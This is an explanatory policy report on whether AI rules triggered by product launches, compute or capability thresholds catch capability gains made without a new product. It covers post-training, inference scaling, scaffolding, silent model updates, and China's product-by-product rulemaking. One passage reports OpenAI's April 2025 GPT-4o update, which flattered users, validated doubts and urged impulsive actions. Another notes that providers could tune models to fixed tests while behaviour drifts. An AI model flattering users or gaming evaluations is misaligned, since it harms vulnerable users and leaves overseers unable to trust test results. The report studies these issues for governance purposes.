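# Can AI rules triggered by products catch capability gains that come without a new product?

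## What sets an AI rule in motion, and what can change without setting it off?

Governments regulate AI through laws, orders and official guidance, but few of these rules bind every developer all the time. Most begin to apply when a company does something specific, such as launch a certain kind of service, sell software for a sensitive purpose like hiring, or train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The fact or event that makes a legal duty apply is the rule's trigger. AI models can become more capable without any such event, and a regulator who waits for the trigger may learn of the change late or never.

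Suppose a company launches a chatbot called Alder in January to help office workers draft letters and summarise documents. Over the spring, the company trains the model behind Alder further, mostly on programming exercises, because customers want better help with spreadsheets. As a side effect, the model gets better at finding flaws in software. At launch it could find one in twenty of the flaws that a tester had planted in a piece of software, and by June it finds fourteen in twenty. That skill helps both people who repair software and people who break into it. Alder still has the same name, interface and declared purpose. This is a capability gain without a new product, meaning a rise in what a model can do, or in what anyone knows it can do, without a new product, named release or new category of use.

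The flaw-finding example is made up, but product names commonly outlast the models behind them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines the release notes of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Outside programmers have been able to reach the company's model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and over nineteen months DeepSeek documented ten releases of the model behind that name. DeepSeek announced those releases, so an attentive customer could follow them. Other changes are harder to see. Eight of the nine model providers in the study keep a public log of changes, but the logs cover launches and prices far more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated version of the model is answering at a given time. The study used only public material, and a provider may well tell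 a regulator more than it tells its customers.

### From model to use

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, together with the design that turns an input into an output. Under *Recital 97*, an explanatory note to the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI), a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A product is a system that a company offers to customers under a name. Use is what people do with the product, or what the seller says it is for.

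Many products can run on the same model. A developer can sell access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model and receives its answers. A bank's help desk, a tutoring app and a search tool for lawyers may all use one model. EU law classes models that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many systems as general-purpose AI models. EU regulators may treat at least 10,000 registered business users as a sign that a single model has a high impact on the market, notes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor. If the company behind Alder sells access to its model, the new skill reaches every customer's product at once, without those customers doing anything.

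### How a model gains abilities

Training sets a model's weights. In the first and largest run, called pre-training, the model predicts an enormous body of text piece by piece, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total is the training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed.

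Post-training is all the training that follows that first large run. It includes fine-tuning on examples of a particular task and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Alder's spring lessons were post-training. This stage once took a tiny share of total compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reported estimates from industry observers of 10 to 20 percent, and many of those observers expected the share to grow.

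Inference is running a trained model to produce answers, and inference compute is the computation this takes. The same model does better on many tasks with more inference compute, even though its weights don't change. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that could only comment on a page of code may, with scaffolding, run the program, detect a crash and try something else.

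What people know about a model can also change while the model itself stays the same. Testers see only the abilities that their tests bring out, and trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. A cursory test of Alder in January might have found no flaws where a thorough one found one in twenty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that some abilities may appear only after fine-tuning or better prompting. A developer can therefore release a model without fully knowing what it can do.

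More training changes the model itself, while new tools or more inference compute change the system around it. Abraham and Bucknall find that current legal duties apply mainly to the model, although many of the changes providers make after launch are to the surrounding system.

### Five kinds of trigger

An application-based, or product-triggered, rule applies to a named kind of product or service. For example, China's regulation on recommendation algorithms covers companies that use them to spread information, set prices or dispatch workers. A later Chinese regulation covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates content such as deepfakes. The duties are tailored to the application. Deep synthesis providers must get a person's consent before altering their face or voice, which would make no sense as a requirement for a system that assigns deliveries.

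A rule can instead be triggered by a deployment category, which is a legally listed area of use. Annex III of the EU AI Act is such a list. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the example of a tool that scores and ranks job candidates for recruiters, which counts as high-risk under the entry on employment. According to *High-risk AI systems*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system falls under Annex III when its intended use lies in a sensitive area. A chatbot that could rank candidates well therefore stays outside if nobody offers or adapts it for that job. The list imposes few duties for now, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the main obligations for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

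Compute thresholds depend on how much arithmetic is used to train a model, regardless of its product or purpose. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", the label for the most capable class, once its training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

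Measured capability is the most direct trigger. A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The best-known examples are company policies, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists three: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The AI Act also has a capability test. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that they do, which the developer may contest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives an example that fits Alder, a threshold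 based on how well a model scores at identifying software vulnerabilities.

The remaining kind, the entity-based trigger, depends on the developer. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, for example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, whichever loans or accounts they offer. For AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than a set amount, illustratively $1 billion a year, on research and development of broadly capable AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulations use thresholds based on computing power, revenue or spending more often than thresholds based on capability.

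A single law may combine several triggers, as the AI Act does. That is one reason to keep triggers separate from the distinction between horizontal and vertical regulation. In *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) define a horizontal approach as one comprehensive law for the many effects of AI, and a vertical approach as separate rules for separate applications or types of AI. These terms describe how broad a law is, not what triggers it. The draft AI Act they discussed was horizontal, yet it sorted AI into four risk groups by application. It banned uses such as social scoring, treated others as high-risk, including hiring and law enforcement, and set some transparency requirements for applications such as chatbots. A law can therefore cover every sector of the economy and still not be triggered when a model improves but its uses stay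 the same.

### Scope, moment and subject

Whether a rule would catch a gain like Alder's depends on whether it covers the model, when it requires a fresh assessment, and which risks the assessor must look for. Knowing the trigger is not enough to answer all three questions, which apply to every rule in the chapters that follow.

What an AI rule covers depends mostly on what triggers it. It also depends on who in the supply chain the rule applies to, because a duty on the seller of a hiring tool may not cover the developer of the model inside it. A rule that applies only to products on the market can leave out models that a developer runs internally, before or without releasing them.

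The moment a rule applies is harder to identify, partly because regulators can learn different facts at different times. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this "determination time": a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can measure capabilities only once there is a model to test, and can observe effects on the public only after deployment. The moment also depends on what the law requires after the initial check, which may be nothing, a new assessment after certain changes, or continuous assessment, which the European Commission expects for models with systemic risk. When only certain changes trigger a new assessment, the law's wording matters. The AI Act's phrase for high-risk systems is "substantial modification", an unplanned later change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives examples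 of changes that bear on reassessment, including extending a medical tool to a new condition and moving from supporting a decision to making it automatically.

Abraham and Bucknall complain that terms like "substantial modification" and "material change" rarely come with a clear threshold for how far a system's behaviour must shift. They propose three graded duties instead. A jump in measured capability, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller drift in behaviour would require the provider to update its documentation. The provider would record changes to components, such as the tools or the amount of inference compute a model may use, in a disclosure log. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they concede that providers could tune a model to a fixed set of tests while its behaviour drifted elsewhere. Still, the scheme would have caught Alder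 in the spring if the tests had included a search for software flaws.

That proviso concerns what an assessment examines. In its example of the candidate-ranking tool, the European Commission warns that the software could give low rankings to applicants of a certain gender or with disabilities. Assessors need to check for that harm, but the check won't show them whether the underlying model can break into a computer.

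Suppose Alder's home country has a rule for chatbots, which is also invented. Providers must test for illegal and false content before launch and again whenever they retrain the model. Alder is a chatbot, so it falls within the rule's scope, and its retraining in the spring triggers a new test at the right moment. But the test has the wrong subject. The testers ask Alder thousands of questions about crime, medicine and elections, mark the answers and approve it without giving it a program to attack.

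Legislators could add hacking to the list of things to test. If they also dropped the repeat test to save providers money, Alder would be tested only in January, when it found one flaw in twenty, and the rule would now fail because of its timing. A law that required monthly hacking tests only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have the right subject and timing, but it would still miss Alder if all the model's training, including the spring training, used a tenth of that compute.

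## How much can an existing model improve without a new product?

Alder got better at finding software flaws because its developer trained it further. Extra training is one of five ways such a gain can happen. Users can let a model work longer on each task, programmers can build better tools around it, and the developer can swap in a newer version under the old name. Testers can also discover, months after launch, an ability the model already had. Real cases often combine these, since a new version may arrive with new tools and a larger computing budget. The most useful evidence therefore comes from experiments that hold the model fixed and change one thing.

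Most of that evidence is scores on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that a program or an expert can mark. Engineers measure the amount of text a model reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. Some testers convert scores into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. They measure a task's length by the hours a human expert would need to do it.

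### Further training of the same base model

After pre-training, a model can continue a text well but is poor at carrying out tasks. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and recover from errors. In an early measurement, METR, a research non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, gave 195 tasks to successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 inside the same simple scaffold (METR 2024). The tasks ranged from repairing a server to estimating quantities without internet access. The base model succeeded on 5 percent of them, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30 percent. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, a new generation of model, improved METR's best agent by about as much.

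The 5 percent may be too low, because METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the base model. The base model was also not the version that OpenAI launched in March 2023, so the 25 points reflect work done before the launch as well as the June update.

A better-known comparison dates from late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared o1 at its high-effort setting with GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 48 to 77 percent. On MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of competition problems, it rose from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI estimated that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and argued that the same amount of extra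 pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and OpenAI has not published the compute figures. Epoch AI also gives an example where the base model is certain to be the same, because both scores come from a single training run. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10 percent on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps. The run used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model.

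o1 also writes much more than GPT-4o before each answer, which further complicates the comparison. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning. He used two Anthropic models, the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 and an October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he took to be its base. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's score against the number of tokens it used, then read off what it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. Any lead that remained at that length was the direct effect of training.

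On MATH Level 5, the direct effect was 6 percentage points, and reasoning for up to 30 times as long added another 28. The corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, and 4 and 45 points on a mock competition exam. These figures depend on one pair of models, an assumption that the two are related, and a linear trend fitted to a few points. The training contributed to the second gain as well, because reinforcement learning taught the model to make use of long reasoning. The figures suggest that much of the gain from post-training doesn't appear until someone pays for longer reasoning.

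### More computation per task

A model can spend extra tokens on one long attempt, in which it plans, checks its work and corrects mistakes, or on many separate attempts, of which only one has to succeed. Both methods work best when something outside the model shows whether an answer is right, such as whether a program runs or a break-in succeeds. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimates that using ten times the inference compute on a task can help roughly as much as using three to ten times the pre-training compute. The gains often level off once inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten.

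The most detailed measurements concern hacking and come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the testing company Irregular studied models from November 2025 and earlier. Older models gained little from a larger token budget because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from errors. Newer models productively used 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers normally allow. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the upper limit cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. But each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by only about the same number of percentage points, so steady progress on hard tasks needs exponentially more tokens.

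AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had calculated in February 2026 that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. At that pace, it would take about a year of new models to match the sixfold or sevenfold rise that came from the larger token budget alone.

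The 14-hour estimate deserves some caution because it is longer than any task in the collection. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Separate evidence from a longer exercise supports the same conclusion, though. AISI built a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, which it thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, and found that no model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

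Outside hacking, the benefit depends heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other benchmarks, all with the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit more than one answer per attempt. In half the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, how good it was. It got no feedback in the rest.

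| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
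| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. In medicine, by contrast, the budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect. The two larger gains varied widely between models, and the one for FrontierMath is based on only 12 problems.

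The scoring also favoured the models. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9 when it was not. An attacker trying to get into a computer can tell whether an attempt has worked, but somebody asking a chatbot an obscure question can't tell which answer is right.

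More inference can also make up for less training, within limits. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a project for a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each token budget. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. Those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times and doesn't match its own token counts.)

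This comparison is between models that also differ in age, data and training methods, so it can't show what a particular model would do with 14 times the tokens. The analysis's other finding is easier to rely on because it held across the benchmarks. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget, and gains from extra tokens shrank and then stopped, so a user can get more out of an existing model by using more tokens, but only up to a point.

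### Better scaffolding and tools

Giving a model its first good set of tools can improve its performance a great deal. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's o3, which scored well above its unaided level once it had tools, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gives Claude models access to outside tools and databases. Both examples use a model without tools as the baseline. Results conflict on how much improving an already competent scaffold helps.

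METR has repeatedly found little improvement. In its 2024 study, it gave GPT-4 better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30 to 38 percent, a difference that could have been chance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested commercial software. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a plain loop of acting and observing, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in METR's own, more elaborate scaffold. When METR resampled the results to see how stable they were, Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7 percent of samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5 percent. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

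One reason may be that the companies built these products for people who check on the work, while METR's tests run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, though there was no user to respond. METR also acknowledges that its adaptation of both products was rough and that some prompt changes might have helped.

Starace (2026) found much larger differences in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. Starace, an independent researcher, ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points. Before the experiment, Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffolds, but the Opus result contradicted this.

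The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the gap may come partly from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organises the work. This distinction matters less to a regulator than to a scientist, because adding tools is also a way to improve an existing model. A more serious doubt is that Starace switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already plans by itself.

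In programming, the choice of scaffold seems to affect cost more than ability. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that when the same model ran in different scaffolds, its pass rates were within 8 points of each other, but the number of tokens it used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. A scaffold that uses fewer tokens can indirectly raise what a model achieves, because the same money buys many more attempts.

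### Updates under an old name

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT at the time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the company had meant to improve the model's default personality. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version gave responses aimed at pleasing people, to the point of validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the update. The product name did not change, which was not unusual. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had gone through five major updates since its launch.

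According to these accounts, the April update made GPT-4o do some things far more readily, but none suggests that the model could do anything on 26 April that it couldn't do on 24 April. A rule about harm to vulnerable users should catch that kind of change, but for a rule about hacking or weapons it would be a false alarm. However, OpenAI makes these updates by post-training, which also raised GPT-4's score on METR's tasks from 5 to 30 percent, so a similar update can also bring users a gain in ability.

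Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became more capable while keeping the same name. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed a simulated attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and failed at a second, Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always need a new release.

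With only ten attempts on each side, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck. But a broader comparison supports AISI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. The early version of Mythos Preview scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the trend. The later version was about seven months ahead, with a plausible range of 3 to 13.

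Epoch AI identifies the weaker version as an internal checkpoint and the stronger one as the version Anthropic gave to selected partners on 7 April 2026, so neither result shows a product improving while customers were using it. AISI's first test was already out of date when the partners received the model. Anyone who relied on that test would have underestimated the partners' version, even though the model name on the report was correct.

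Developers also release improvements as minor versions. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes on software tasks, which METR called an incremental improvement in line with the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The gap of about 25 minutes is much smaller than the uncertainty, since the newer model's horizon could be anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. Small steps like this are hard to detect one at a time, but they can add up over a run of releases like DeepSeek's.

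### Abilities that come to light late

A model's abilities can also surprise people when neither the model nor its tools have changed, as in the experiments with larger budgets. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. When McFadyen and colleagues tested it again on Humanity's Last Exam, with feedback on its answers, it was still improving at 5 million tokens, nearly 80 times the usual budget. A standard test at launch would have stopped long before that and recorded failures on questions the model could answer.

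Events outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to look for flaws in their own software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. One explanation is that the new model was much better at finding flaws. Another is that many people suddenly started looking, with up to $100 million in credits to pay for it, and that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws.

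Epoch AI takes the second explanation seriously. A start-up called AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it in a large body of code, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, provides stronger evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools.

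Epoch AI concludes that the new model was clearly better at exploiting flaws (turning them into working attacks), but that older models were already very good at finding them. If so, part of the surge in April and May came from an ability that AI already had and people discovered late. Running the older models on the same code with the same budget would test this directly.

### How often is there no new product?

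A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still argue that the large jumps come with newly named models, so a rule tied to launches would catch most of what matters. There is good evidence for this view. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. The version of Mythos Preview that was seven months ahead of the trend reached its first outside users as a named release. Older models' gains are also limited. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones.

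By a rough count of its public log, METR added results for 20 individually named models between March 2025 and May 2026, along with some Qwen models that the log does not list separately. Nineteen of the 20 had their own release names, and the exception was the early version of Mythos Preview.

But METR mostly tests notable releases, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A list of launches doesn't record how a model changed between launches, and the multiples between generations don't show how the gains arrived. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 25-fold rise happened in several steps, some of them made by post-training.

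The sceptic's point also depends on what counts as a new product. Ten of the 20 models in METR's log have a decimal in their version number, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. These new releases do the same kinds of work as the models before them. A rule that applies to every named release would cover them, but one triggered only by a new category of product would not.

| Route | Does the model change? | Is there a new product? |
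|---|---|---|
| Further post-training | Yes | Only if the developer releases the result under a new name, as with o1; even then the category may be old |
| More inference compute | No | No, unless the developer sells the larger budget as a separate service |
| Better scaffolding | No | Sometimes: Claude Code is a product, but a customer's private scaffold is not |
| Update under an old name | Yes | No; a minor version is a new release in an old category |
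| Late discovery | No | No |

The developer largely decides whether a gain from post-training comes with a new product. OpenAI released one round of extra training as the June 2023 update to GPT-4 and another as o1. If it had released o1 in ChatGPT as another update to GPT-4o, users would have had the same model without a product launch.

It is unknown how often developers do this with a substantial gain in ability. Few cases are documented, and the clearest, Mythos Preview, took place before release. Few outsiders could find more, given the gaps Abraham and Bucknall found in providers' change logs. To count them properly, someone would need to run the same demanding tests on the same named products every month or so.

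Counting events would not capture the gains from inference compute, because they don't happen on a particular date. Any customer with a capable model and a task that can be checked can raise the compute budget on any day, without the developer doing anything. AISI adds that budgets become easier to afford as the price per token falls. An attack that is too expensive to attempt when a model launches may be cheap a year later, even though the model and its name haven't changed.

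## Why has China written a new rule for each new kind of AI product?

China regulates AI mainly through separate rules for different kinds of online service. Typically, a product alarms the public or the Communist Party, officials study it, and a rule for services of that kind takes effect months or years later. Those officials would have had nothing to notice when Alder improved in the spring. Since 2024, Chinese plans and guidance have moved towards managing risks throughout a model's life, but most of that newer material does not bind developers.

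The agency behind most of the rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator founded in 2014 whose central task is controlling online content. Much of the history below comes from *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a study of how the CAC's early rules came about by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It draws on state media, official documents and conversations with people who advised on the drafts.

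### From product to rule

By 2016, China's most popular news app was Toutiao, owned by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. An algorithm chose stories to match each reader's interests. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the company should not try to instil values in users and that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that algorithms made editors-in-chief even more necessary. Its website published three articles attacking recommendation algorithms on consecutive days in September 2017. The following April, the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

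The CAC did not publish a draft rule on recommendation algorithms until August 2021. By then the agency had other concerns as well. In September 2020, a magazine reported that delivery apps set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights, and the article caused a national outcry. Advisers on the rule told Sheehan that the article was why the rule protects workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

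Face-swapping followed a similar course. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video went viral. Two months later, legislators announced amendments to the civil code to protect people's likenesses. A face-swapping app called Zao became a hit in August, and in November the CAC issued a hurried rule on online video and audio that banned AI-made fake news and required labels on faked footage. The fuller regulation on deep synthesis took effect in January 2023.

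That regulation covered much more than face swaps. In a 2020 report, the technology company Tencent had argued that "deepfake" was an unfair name for all AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted the term, along with a broad definition that included generated text. Tencent had wanted to discourage heavy regulation, but Sheehan suggests that its report may have helped to widen the rule.

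The CAC and two ministries signed the deep synthesis regulation on 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The regulation already covered chatbots, but officials decided that it was not enough. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that its requirements reflected the earlier worry about deepfakes. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft of a new regulation that had almost the same scope but paid more attention to text and training data. The draft would have required both the training data and the chatbot's answers to be "true and accurate", which might have been impossible for any chatbot. The final interim measures took effect in August 2023 and were much less restrictive.

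The response to ChatGPT is the closest China's early rules came to addressing a gain in capability. Legally, ChatGPT was a better version of something the deep synthesis regulation already covered. But it was also a world-famous new product, so it's unclear whether officials would have acted if an existing Chinese chatbot had become just as good without a new product launch.

Content labelling is an exception to the pattern, because no new product prompted the separate labelling measures that took effect in September 2025. They set out in more detail a duty that already appeared in the 2019 rule on video and audio and in the deep synthesis regulation.

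The rule on humanlike companions returned to the usual sequence. Asia Times reports that the cases behind it included a 75-year-old man who sought a divorce after falling in love with an AI avatar. In September 2025, an official framework of AI risks placed addiction to humanlike interaction above loss of control over AI, according to ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*. The CAC released a draft rule on 27 December. It covered services offered to the public that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. *Beijing Is Watching Your Chatbot Girlfriend* (2026) reported that five agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026 and gave companies until 15 July to comply. The rule would probably not cover a chatbot for drafting office letters, even if the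 chatbot became very good at finding software flaws.

| Product | Drew official attention | Rule took effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toutiao and other recommendation apps | 23 December 2016 | 1 March 2022 | 5 years 2 months |
| Face-swap videos and apps | February 2019 | 10 January 2023 | About 3 years 11 months |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 (launch) | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months |
| AI-generated content (labelling) | No single product | 1 September 2025 | Not comparable |
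| Humanlike companions | September 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 10 months |

The starting dates involve some judgement. If Toutiao's troubles began with the articles of September 2017, the first lag falls to about four and a half years. Officials may also have worried about companions before adding them to the framework. The table also omits stopgaps such as the rule on video and audio, which the CAC issued only nine months after the viral face swap.

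Still, the choice of dates alone can't explain the fall from years to months. The pandemic delayed the first two rules, and by 2023 the CAC had earlier texts to copy from. But even in eight and a half months, the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks would double almost twice at the pace AISI measured in early 2026. The wait could be even longer for a gain without a new product, because there may be no event to start the process.

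### Why officials chose this method

The party originally wanted to control what people read and watch. Since 1949 it had largely decided which news stories were featured prominently, and even on the early internet it could hold a person responsible for featuring a story. Sheehan argues that Toutiao threatened this control by letting an algorithm choose the stories. The resulting regulation requires companies to adjust lists of popular topics by hand to fit "mainstream value orientations", but it never uses the term "artificial intelligence". The CAC was regulating a new way of distributing content that happened to use AI.

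This starting point helps explain both what triggered the early rules and what they covered. If the danger lies in what the public sees, it makes sense to regulate services that show things to the public. A model's ability to break into computers is a different kind of danger, and it can grow without any change in what a service shows its users.

Other agencies and outsiders broadened the rules, but their additions also concerned harms that people had already seen in existing services. For example, China's competition authority co-signed the final regulation on recommendation algorithms, which banned using them for monopolistic practices. The draft had no such ban.

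Officials could also reuse the same tools from one regulation to the next. The regulation on recommendation algorithms created a registry where companies file information about algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Sheehan traces the idea to two possible sources. Liu Deliang, a law professor, called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment that he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. An expert advising the CAC also mentioned New York City's directory of algorithms used by its own agencies. The deep synthesis regulation added a filing process for companies that provide technical support, and the measures on generative AI sent chatbot providers to the same registry. Regulators then began to use the registry almost as a licensing system, although the written rules had not changed.

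Each round of rulemaking also gave officials practice in a field they knew little about. At one meeting with the CAC, ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms with metaphors and simplified language. Because the agency lacked expertise, it relied on outside experts, and more than a hundred might advise on a single regulation. Sheehan expected the knowledge and tools from these targeted rules to help officials write a general national AI law later.

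Defenders of the method value its speed. When the CAC issued its 2019 rule on video and audio, an analysis on the agency's website praised it for putting urgent needs first. Regulators also often issue a quick rule as a trial, see which requirements work, and then replace or extend it. Sheehan considers this an intentional strategy, even though it can look haphazard.

The other main advantage of separate rules is that they can impose specific duties. Besides requiring consent for altered faces, China's rules let users switch off recommendations and require delivery companies to allow for riders' rest. It would be hard to include duties this specific in a single law for all AI. The delivery companies responded to the requirement placed on them. An engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, and Meituan claimed in its registry filing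 that it calculated four delivery times and gave riders the longest. It is less clear whether riders' lives improved, since anecdotal evidence suggests that the work remains gruelling.

Speed and precision sometimes conflicted. The hurried 2019 rule left companies unsure which applications it covered and how to label their content. The deep synthesis regulation was drafted more carefully but took years to write, and within weeks of signing it, officials were dealing with a product they had not anticipated.

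### Duties across a model's life

An AI model's lifecycle runs from collecting data and training the model to releasing, operating and eventually withdrawing it. A duty that covered the whole lifecycle would apply even without a new kind of product. Chinese documents increasingly call for such duties, but the documents differ greatly in legal force.

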